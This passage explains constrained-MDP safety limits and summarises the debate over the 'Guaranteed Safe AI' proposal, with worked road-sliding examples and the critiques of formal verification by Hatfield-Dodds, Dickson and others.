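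An achievable limit can still be a bad one. With a limit of 10, every courier in the original example is feasible, so a proof of feasibility provides no evidence of safety. Limits inferred from demonstrations carry over whatever level of risk the demonstrators accepted. The optimal multiplier measures how much return would be lost under a stricter limit, but not how much people should give up to prevent an accident.

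### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers have debated whether this kind of reasoning could work for AI systems much more general than a courier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that a system should have a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In a constrained MDP, these correspond to the transition probabilities, the cost function with its limit, and the proof or test of feasibility.

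The world model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification, but it need not describe anything else. Where feasible, it must also overestimate what could happen rather than omit possibilities. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather have researchers identify the threats that worry them and work on those directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even with such rules, accurate enough models and data would be hard to obtain. He is therefore extremely sceptical that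 formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

Dickson also says advocates of the approach promise a 0% failure rate in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the position paper, whose specifications may allow some probability of harm. The reply answers the charge of demanding perfection, but the bound on that probability still comes from the world model.

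Every proof that a policy is feasible in a known model only shifts the problem from checking the policy to checking the model. This is useful when the model is easier to check, as in a board game, where the rules give the transition probabilities. That is much less true of a system that talks to people, because its world model would have to predict how they respond.

In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the position paper's side, one commenter asked how anyone could overestimate the possible effects on human psychology without missing any, or specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Another comment dismissed the idea that such overestimates could be both sound and informative.

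In the road example, a designer who knows nothing about the probability of sliding must allow for every value from 0 to 100%. This set of models certainly contains the true one, so the safety guarantee is valid, but the best robust policy drives fast only 5% of the time. If the real probability is 10%, that policy's return is 5.24, compared with 7.28 for a designer who knows the probability and 5 for always driving slow. Nearly all the benefit of driving fast is lost. To be useful, the set of models must be narrower and still include the true one.

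A guarantee depends on a model, and monitoring the system while it runs can test that model. The same sceptical comment supported such monitoring but missed this use of it, calling it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. For example, a vehicle's certificate might assume a 10% chance of sliding per fast step. Under that assumption, the chance of 120 or more slides in 1,000 fast steps is only about 2%. An operator who observes 120 slides therefore has good reason to slow the vehicle down before relying on the certificate any further.

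Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence all at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one assumed to be safe, and an artificial general intelligence as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. Their definition of safety is much stricter than a limit on expected cost, so the result doesn't rule out the bounded probabilities of harm that the position paper allows.

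The approach looks most promising for software, because a program's instructions are already a complete set of rules. One participant in the discussion considered much of the plan immature but still thought AI systems could help make software more secure.
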